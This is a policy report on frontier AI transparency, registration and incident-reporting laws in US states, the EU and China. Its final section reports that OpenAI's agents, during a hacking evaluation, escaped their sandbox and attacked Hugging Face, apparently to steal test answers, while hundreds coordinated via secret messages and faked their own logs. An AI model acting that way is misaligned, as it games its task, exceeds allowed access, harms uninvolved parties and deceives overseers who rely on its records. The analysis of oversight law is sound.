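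The first camp answers that reporting can grow into control. Belfield (2024) sets out how in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies first have to give notice of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually get approval. Reports on data centres lead to usage reports and then inspections. For safety testing, companies first share their own results, then independent bodies test the models, and finally regulators decide whether to allow release. Each stage builds on the one before, so officials would not have to design a licensing system from scratch.

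Belfield thinks it may take years or decades to build the domestic and international institutions he proposes. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the sequence might not get past the notices. If it arrives much later, there would be time to finish the sequence, but by then chips might have spread so widely, and algorithms improved so much, that watching large data centres would no longer reveal the important training runs. Hardware tracking is therefore harder to postpone than most other parts of the sequence, even for someone who expects powerful AI much later.

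By Barnett's own account, however, hardware tracking is not enough. He warns that a government may lose the option of restraint if it lets anyone develop a catastrophically dangerous system. A government that knew the location of every chip could still lose that option if a company trained such a system in a registered data centre. Officials would have to recognise the danger and intervene before that happened, which is why he also wants companies to report their capabilities.

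Barnett adds that these measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less assurance. ARI's plan, for example, relies on examiners and court orders and does not require chip tracking. It could work against a few identifiable American companies, but would do little about a model trained in secret or abroad.

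## The case against mandatory reporting and registration

The third camp includes the Trump administration, free-market think tanks and investors in young AI companies. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, calls the camp's guiding principle "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* explains that, under this principle, people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. A duty to report conflicts with this principle because it applies before anything has gone wrong.

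Taken strictly, the principle rules out almost any advance mandate, but it makes an exception for near-term threats. That exception has been harder to dismiss since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Trump officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among them after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

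Few critics oppose every kind of reporting. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, but said it could consider federal transparency requirements if they passed a strict cost-benefit test. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". So most of the argument is about who should impose the duties, on whom, and in what form.

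President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence, to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. Critics thought this stretched the law far beyond its purpose. Trump, who revoked the order, called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The legal complaint was reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a reporting duty that a legislature passes as an ordinary statute.

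### Whether registration leads to licensing

Thierer argues that America would not lead the world in digital technology if "50 State Computer Bureaus", or a single Californian one, had licensed every aspect of computing. Opponents fear that an AI register would be the start of such a bureau. A register gives officials a list of developers, an office to maintain it and penalties for failing to register, so a short amendment could let the office refuse a registration.

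Supporters have given opponents some reason to worry that reporting requirements could lead to stricter regulation. Belfield's plan openly starts with notices of training runs and ends with government approval. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence needed for future regulation.

Registers outside AI have sometimes come to work partly like licences. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required American food factories to register with the Food and Drug Administration. In 2011 the Food Safety Modernization Act let the agency suspend the registration of a factory whose food posed a serious danger, and a suspended factory may not sell food. This change required a second act of Congress, and new factories still do not have to wait for approval. The example shows that the risk opponents describe is real, though one case cannot show how common it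 is.

In AI, legislators have more often weakened their proposals than strengthened them. Like California and New York, Colorado retreated, replacing its broad AI act with a narrower one on automated decisions, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). But these retreats happened before anyone had run a register, so they are little evidence of what New York's office will want after ten years. The audits in Illinois are also a step towards stricter rules.

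Opponents can't protect companies from government control just by defeating registers. The White House had neither a register nor a licensing law when it asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos.

Careful drafting can make registration less likely to turn into licensing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before release, with power to recommend safeguards but not to approve or block a model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Without that deadline, an understaffed office could delay a release indefinitely, which would amount to refusing a licence. A later Congress could remove these protections, but it would not need an existing register to pass a licensing law.

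### Compelled speech

The free-speech objection has had the most success in court. Requiring a company to publish something regulates its speech, so the First Amendment limits what American governments can require. Trump's order directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might unconstitutionally compel disclosure.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a legal challenge often depends on which of three tests the judge applies. Strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that dictate what someone says, requires the government to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive it. Laws regulating speech connected with selling a product generally face an intermediate test and must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The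 most lenient test allows compelled statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

Courts have recently narrowed the lenient test. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, blocked a state law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children and how the services reduced those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions about what was harmful. In AI transparency reports, companies similarly have to describe a product's dangers and their response to them.

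A Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November 2026 on climate disclosure gives a better idea of which AI duties might survive a constitutional challenge. By two votes to one, the judges let California require large companies to publish their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). They held that the state's requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and to report climate-related financial risk, were probably unconstitutional. The court thought the risk reports involved predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments. The dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports too, and further appeals are possible.

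By analogy, a company's training compute or the date of an incident looks like direct emissions, because each is a fact about the company's own operations. A published estimate of whether a model could help someone build a weapon looks more like the climate-risk report. Frontier AI frameworks fall somewhere between, since the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have. The objection therefore most threatens the disclosures that are most useful to regulators, who learn far more from a company's judgment of its model's dangers than from basic details such as its address.

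The first direct test in AI concerns a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 a district judge refused, reasoning that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped the public compare products. But he applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on 18 November. A win for California would help other laws that require factual disclosures, but might not do much for those that require published risk assessments.

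Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about the product instead of judgments, and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A state could also make the judgments itself by testing models and publishing its own conclusions. If opponents win the free-speech argument, governments may therefore respond by building larger testing teams.

### Sensitive files in government hands

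Disclosure can also expose a company's trade secrets. xAI told the court that AB 2013, California's law on AI training data, would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, Bloomberg Law reports in *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Confidential filing avoids publication, but it puts valuable information from several companies in one place, where hackers could steal it. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records from background checks on 21.5 million people. An account of how an unreleased model's safeguards failed would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services.

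How serious this is depends on what the government stores. Anyone who stole New York's register would get little more than names and contact details. The confidential summaries of internal risk assessments are more sensitive. Full test results or model weights would be even more sensitive, but the California and New York laws do not require companies to file them. Testers can often work on the developer's computers, so the state does not need to keep a copy of the model. Thieves can also attack the companies, which hold much more.

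Each additional state that collects the summaries creates another copy to protect. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could spare companies some duplicate filing, but a breach of the platform might expose every company's reports at once. The security risk is a good reason to collect little information and protect it well. It is a stronger objection to the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, which would hold details of training methods and data, than to New York's existing register.

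### Different rules in different states

Trump's order says "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" is especially hard on start-ups. Thierer adds that a company selling one model nationwide has to meet the strictest state's rules, so voters in California or New York effectively decide for everyone else. He also points out that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available in Washington. This is a fair point about testing in particular, since a state without classified information about biological weapons would have trouble judging whether a model gives useful help with one.

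The patchwork is much smaller for frontier reporting than for AI as a whole. State legislatures considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), but many concern other matters, such as companion chatbots. The order's own example, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, was not a frontier reporting law. Only California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws, and the three laws have much in common. Where their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, a company can always use the shortest one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft federal bill closely tracked all three laws.

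Other states may not copy as closely, and a company could reasonably prefer filing one form to filing 20. That is an argument for a national reporting law, which Congress has not yet passed. LawAI, a legal research institute, told critics of New York's original bill that if such state laws fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. Critics who object only to differences between states need to say what should happen until Congress passes a national law.

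### Who gains from the paperwork

Thierer quotes the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". He cites an essay by Colin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in start-ups, for the claim that start-ups, or "Little Tech", struggle with compliance. The reasoning is sound, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety office costing $5 million a year would ruin a company with $10 million in revenue but is trivial for one with $50 billion.

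Legislators anticipated this problem and used the revenue test to exempt small start-ups from publishing a framework. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that defining which models the rules should cover is still difficult, since a broad definition burdens fairly harmless ones. The exemption also doesn't remove an advantage for the companies whose practices shaped the rules. They already produce much of the required information, but a new rival that manages safety differently may have to write a second set of documents to meet the requirements.

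OpenAI has argued on both sides of this question. It strongly opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025 it warned Newsom about the cost of state rules, writing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and later backed the stronger laws in New York and Illinois. On 21 August 2026, it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53.

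The attack on Hugging Face had happened a month earlier without triggering the law's reporting duties. OpenAI wanted developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information. Both are substantive requirements that go well beyond filing reports.

Many observers were suspicious of OpenAI's request for more regulation in California. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller developers. He also said the protections might be necessary. A Business Insider journalist thought OpenAI was advertising how good its unreleased models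 were at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, who had followed the company's lobbying, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request.

The moat theory explains only part of this history. If OpenAI had seen disclosure laws mainly as protection from competitors, it would have had good reason to support them from the start. The theory fits the 2026 request better. By then OpenAI had accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" to improve its own security, and a stronger law would make rivals do the same. Alarm after the attack would also explain the request.

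The effect on competition depends more on who would have to comply than on OpenAI's motives. If California kept its revenue threshold, the new duties in OpenAI's amendments would fall mainly on its largest competitors, and small developers would suffer only if legislators later extended the duties to them. Monitoring every training run also takes engineers and computing power, whereas a report mostly takes staff time. Anyone worried that regulation will protect incumbents therefore has more reason to resist OpenAI's amendments than the disclosure law it once opposed.

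## What developer reports and registers of models and compute show

Three American states, the European Union and China require AI developers to file information about their models or services. The American filings show a good deal about how companies describe their safety procedures, but very little about what they are training or which computers they use.

### What companies publish

California, New York and Illinois require nearly identical public documents. Any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, requires seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A customer could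 find most of this on a product page, and none of it directly concerns the model's dangers.

Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the steps they took to follow their frameworks, but the laws set no minimum length or level of detail. A company can comply by including this information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that lawmakers considered before the governor signed it requires machine-readable summaries, which would make companies' claims easier to compare.

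A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and how the company decides whether to use a model extensively internally. The topics are the same in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks as identical. However, the New York State Senate's text requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which California's does not. This could help New York's officials challenge a vague framework.

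A large developer that breaks California's rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois allow the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the seven basic items, but these penalties apply only to large developers.

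The European and Chinese systems differ from the state laws much more than the state laws differ from one another.

| Law | Who files | What and when | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Transparency report by release; framework, reviewed yearly; summary of internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | Framework and transparency report, with redactions |
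| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, plus a company disclosure statement at least every two years | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework and transparency report, with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly audit | Emergency management agency; the attorney general also gets the audit report | Also an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
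| EU AI Act, notification duty | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk |
| China's generative AI filing | Providers of public services that could influence public opinion | Security assessment and filing, in practice before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China, through its local offices | Names of filed services and their providers: 302 services by the end of 2024, with more since |

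Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The company must show that the model meets the threshold, but may argue that it is an exception. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model while it is still in training, when New York may know only the company's name, owners and contacts. The Act also requires companies to keep technical documentation that includes details such as the number of parameters and the computing used, and to hand it over on request.

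The Commission does not have to rely entirely on the companies. It can designate a smaller model itself if it thinks the model poses a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws. The European rules are less clearly suited to a model that a company never offers to anyone else, because the Act mainly governs models placed on the European market.

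China's filings describe services. Because officials can refuse them, the system is a substantive restriction as well as an information duty under the definitions used here. It gives the government a list of the generative AI products that Chinese people can use, along with the companies' own safety assessments, which focus on whether the products produce forbidden content. The total number of filings includes services built for a single industry and is a poor measure of how many frontier models China has. The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

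### Whether a model crosses the line

Under the three state laws, the company itself works out whether a model passes the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the model's active parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

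For a model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This model is just over the American threshold. If the developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. The developer could then have released the model without a transparency report, provided that later training added less than 4 × 10^24 operations. The model would pass the European threshold of 10^25 after about 1.7 trillion tokens, a twelfth of the way through training.

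An inspector who knew how many chips the company used, how fast they ran and for how long could calculate the figure a second way and check it against the first calculation. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 35 days for the full run and would pass the European threshold on the third day.

The three states' standard reports do not require companies to state a model's training compute or its number of parameters or tokens. The National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, but they do not have to send it to the state. If a developer decides that its model falls below the threshold, officials receive nothing, so they cannot tell from the reports whether the model exists.

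Outside researchers can make their own estimates. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, plot figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, for models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 against California's threshold. Such estimates are useful when a model is far above or below the threshold. If an estimate of the model in the example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range would run from 6 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26, and nobody outside the company could be confident whether the law applied. This probably matters little for the biggest developers, who already publish frameworks and accept that the laws cover them, but it matters more for a newcomer or a foreign company whose methods are poorly known.

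The auditors that Illinois requires won't solve this problem, because a company hires one only after accepting that it is a large frontier developer. An auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which a state official reading the public framework might never discover. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. According to CSIS, California legislators added a similar requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed.

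California's legislators recognised that it is difficult to check who the law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier models by what they can do. That approach would avoid calculating training compute, but somebody would have to test a model to know whether its developer had to report it.

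The same report, led by researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries and found that most were better at setting up institutions than at evaluation and verification. It used only public information, so it would have missed checks that governments carry out confidentially. Even so, the gap in the American laws seems to be common.

### Reports on models the public never sees

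The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are the only routine American filings that can cover unreleased models, including those the company never releases. Large developers in California submit them through a portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. The portal also takes incident reports from companies and the public.

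The duty is to send "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not require a list of the models in use, the number of employees using them, or the systems each model can change. A company could apparently comply with a few paragraphs saying that it had examined a coding model, considered whether the model could evade monitoring, and judged the risk low.

A company that made no assessment in a quarter might have nothing to summarise. The framework partly closes this gap. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must then do what it has promised. But the company chooses how often and how thoroughly to assess these risks.

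The summaries can also arrive months after an assessment. New York's guidance asks for them within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, the National Law Review reports. If a company assesses a model on 2 January 2027 and submits its summary on the day of the deadline, the state receives it on 30 April, almost four months later. Officials could still use the summary to study how risks change over several years, but the delay would matter a great deal if the model were dangerous and changing every week.

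New York has more control over the timetable, because its office has to agree to any other schedule, whereas a Californian company can choose a reasonable one and tell the state. The two laws also differ in who may read the summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, so it could ask federal specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons for help. SB 53 allows California's officials to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. California must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. An emergency office without AI specialists may therefore struggle to get expert help with its most technical filings.

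The public learns even less, because all three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. California's annual report will contain anonymised information about incidents but need not describe internal use. New York's can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe trends across companies without naming them. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders cannot see the summaries and so cannot judge whether California has learned anything useful from them.

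Despite these weaknesses, the summaries have some value because companies must put a judgment about unreleased models in writing, and knowingly misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal. Over several quarters, an official could notice that a company had stopped describing a risk as low or had dropped a safeguard it used to mention. The summaries would be much more useful if each followed a standard format with the same few measurements, because it would then be harder for companies to change the subject from one quarter to the next.

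### Who should receive which facts

American states divide information into documents for the public and documents for a few officials. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes a finer division that also includes other developers and independent experts in fields such as biology and computer security.

Only the government would receive information about how a company develops and deploys its models, including current and planned training runs, the models' architecture, the computing power and data used, and statistics on how people use them. All three groups would receive information about risks and safeguards, including safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses, and the company's measures to prevent harm.

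The developer of a model that turns out to be good at finding unknown software flaws, for example, would give officials a list of its training hardware, cloud providers and data centre locations. Rival developers and security experts would not see that list, but they would receive the test results showing what the model can do. They could then check whether their own models had the same ability and prepare defences.

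Kolt and colleagues suggest that a company should receive other developers' information only if it contributes its own. They hope this reciprocity would encourage companies to join and stop them benefiting from others' openness without contributing. They also suggest removing the developer's name from damaging reports before rivals see them, though people might still guess it from the details. Companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

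The scheme addresses a problem that the state laws mostly avoid. A published report has to leave out whatever would help a competitor or an attacker, and the more it leaves out, the less useful it is to officials. A company that can share details with the government but not with its rivals has less reason to withhold them from everyone.

Kolt and colleagues accept that the division is hard to apply in places. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, which rivals should learn about, but it also helps the company build a commercially valuable product. The scheme also seems to protect trade secrets more carefully than dangerous knowledge. In its biological example, competitors would not see a list of training data but would see evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen. Kolt and colleagues require the outside experts to have strong security, and suggest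 that some dangerous findings might go to only part of the government. The same limit should probably apply to rival developers. Kolt did the work while at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were also employed, and this may have made commercial secrecy more prominent.

A duty to report test results could also discourage testing, because a company might decide not to run a test if an alarming result could lead to a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report honestly, combined with penalties for false reports. The protection would have to be narrow enough that a company could still be held responsible for releasing a model it knew to be dangerous, even if it had told the government first.

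The American laws differ oddly from this scheme. Officials receive summaries of risks and safeguards, some of them public, but almost none of the facts about development that Kolt and colleagues would give to the government alone, even though confidential filing suits those facts particularly well.

### Registers of computing power

A model register depends on companies declaring their models. A compute register would start with the machines, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. It could cover data centres, the customers who rent them, or the chips.

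Officials would learn most about a company's plans from a register of large clusters. The owner would report where each cluster was, what chips it contained and how much computing it could do. President Biden's revoked 2023 order required such reports, but the three state laws do not. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for 12 training runs at the American threshold. If its owner had never registered as a developer, officials would have an obvious reason to ask what the cluster was for. But they could not tell from the register alone whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

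Europe has a limited register of compute. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and other details to a European database. The database is meant to help save energy, so it records where large facilities are and how much power they draw, but not what chips they hold or who is training a model there.

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that leading laboratories voluntarily send the British government a "training run report" linking computing hardware to particular models. The report would give the amount of computing, the number and type of chips, how the chips were networked, where they were and who provided them. Laboratories would update it as the work went on, ideally sending the first version at least a month before training began and another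 at least a month before release.

These reports would have let officials check a developer's calculations. Mulani and Whittlestone also wanted them to include the results of capability tests. They argued that early access to a finished model was no substitute, because officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet and may lack the skill to repeat some of the company's tests. They proposed a team of one policy manager and two technical experts. They made their plan voluntary partly because they feared that compulsory reporting would lead companies to share less information, or information of lower quality.

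Many AI developers rent computing from cloud companies. Governments could require these companies to verify who their largest customers are, much as banks do, and to report anyone who buys enough computing to train a frontier model. This would reveal unregistered developers that own no data centre and give officials a record that the developer did not write. The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this requirement for foreign customers in January 2024. CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that sell computing.

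Cloud records would not help with a developer that owns all its chips. A customer could also split its purchases among providers. If it bought 4 × 10^25 operations from each of three providers, each purchase would be well below the American threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed it. The government would have to combine the providers' records to detect this. Training one model across several companies' data centres is technically awkward, but a developer could more easily use one provider for the main run and another for later training.

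A chip register would track individual processors from the factory to their owners and record each resale. It could expose a secret cluster that registers of models, clusters and cloud customers might miss. American export controls already create part of such a record, because sellers need licences to send advanced chips to certain countries. A licence shows where a chip was supposed to go, but officials may not find out if somebody later moves it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Barnett's plan for stopping AI development depends on much wider tracking, including of chips that never leave the United States.

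A register of clusters seems the best place to start for a government that only wants to see what is happening. Few organisations own enough chips to train a frontier model, so few would have to file, and officials could check the entries against electricity use and building permits. Chip tracking is better suited to finding people who are trying to hide. It needs cooperation from manufacturers and foreign governments, and would be hard to justify if officials had no plan to act on what they found.

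### What the forms leave out

None of the state filings specifically requires a company to report how much of its own research AI systems are doing. A company might mention this in an internal-use summary if it considered it a catastrophic risk, but it would choose what to count. Anthropic gave its productivity figure for Mythos voluntarily.

This omission is serious if visibility is meant to help governments prepare for an uncertain arrival date. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the date could move much closer before the change shows up in any new product. An official who saw the automated share of research rise from 5% to 40% in a year would have reason to hurry other preparations, whatever the company's publicly released models could do. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring companies to report on the automation of their research every quarter.

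It is difficult to measure how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. A model might write 90% of the code while people still choose every experiment and interpret the results, or it might write much less code but decide which experiments to run. A single percentage would hide that difference. A useful form would have separate questions about who proposes experiments, who writes the code, who approves changes to training, and how long AI agents work before a person reviews them. Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosures of this kind. Companies would probably interpret the questions differently at first, so changes within one company would be more informative than comparisons between companies.

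The state forms also have no field for the number of copies of a model running inside a company or the date of the next large training run. Companies must know both to allocate their chips. New York may be able to add such facts to its disclosure statement without a new law, but companies have to renew that statement only every two years, unless their ownership or other reported information changes. Because these facts can change within weeks, they would fit better in the quarterly summaries.

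## Whether incident reporting catches the incidents that matter

Incident reports should show officials what went wrong, while routine filings mostly describe what a developer plans and expects. California's incident rules took effect in January 2026 and faced their first serious test that July, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The state office that receives the reports concluded that the rules did not cover the attack.

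### Who found out, and when

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without open internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or break into another company's servers. The models did both, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

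OpenAI noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down without help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own test on 20 July and told the public the next day.

Many of the later details come from METR and Redwood Research, research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. In late August they reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

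By then California's legislature had held a hearing. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public knew about it only because the victim had spoken up and OpenAI had then chosen to explain.

Other incidents took longer to emerge. The hijacking of a German website in May stayed out of the news for about four months, until Reuters linked it to OpenAI's agents in early September. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had had none.

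### The four categories in California's law

A developer has to report an event only if it fits one of the four categories of "critical safety incident" listed in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

One category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so this category does not apply, regardless of which files the agents reached.

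Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The conduct of OpenAI's agents fits well, because they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and escaped their developer's control. But the attack caused far less harm than the category requires, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Loss of control has its own category, but it also requires death or bodily injury. Most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of agents that escaped a sandbox and attacked an uninvolved company, yet the category would not cover that incident unless someone was killed or injured.

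Deception is the only category that does not require actual harm. It covers cases where a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Soon after the attack became public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to it in a piece for LawAI, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task, because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs make deception much easier to establish, but METR and Redwood did not report them until more than two weeks after Snow's testimony.

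The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the exclusion covers the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks, which is not obviously a test of whether models will deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena therefore think this condition is arguably met.

They consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster slightly more likely. But one could reasonably argue that a much worse attack seems more plausible when hundreds of agents cooperate to break into a company and some falsify the records their supervisors rely on. The definition does not specify how large the increase must be or how to measure it.

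The developer must first judge whether an incident shows greater risk, because it owes officials a report only if the incident does. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is wrong, since officials often need a report to make that judgment.

Legislators chose this narrow scope deliberately. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, in order to address opponents' concerns. If the loss-of-control category did not mention death or bodily injury, it would almost certainly have covered the attack. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is sensible, but it does not justify leaving officials to learn about this attack from the news.

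### The same attack under other laws

Arnold and Llerena report that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Both states' laws take effect at the start of 2027, so neither was in force in July 2026, but the same attack next year would raise the same doubts in all three states.

New York nearly adopted a wider definition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered critical failures of technical controls and models acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. A developer would have had to report such an event if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI might have disputed the evidence of risk, but the attack would have fit this definition much better. New York dropped this wording when it adopted much of California's text. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's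 frontier bills, told Mission Local that the one Newsom vetoed, SB 1047, would also have covered the attack.

The European Union's rules may come closer to catching the incidents that matter. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and sets separate deadlines for deaths and other harms. The main uncertainty is how far these duties apply to a model still in internal testing.

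### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they conclude that one has occurred, or have good reason to conclude it. The 24-hour alert for an imminent risk of death or serious injury would probably not have applied to this attack.

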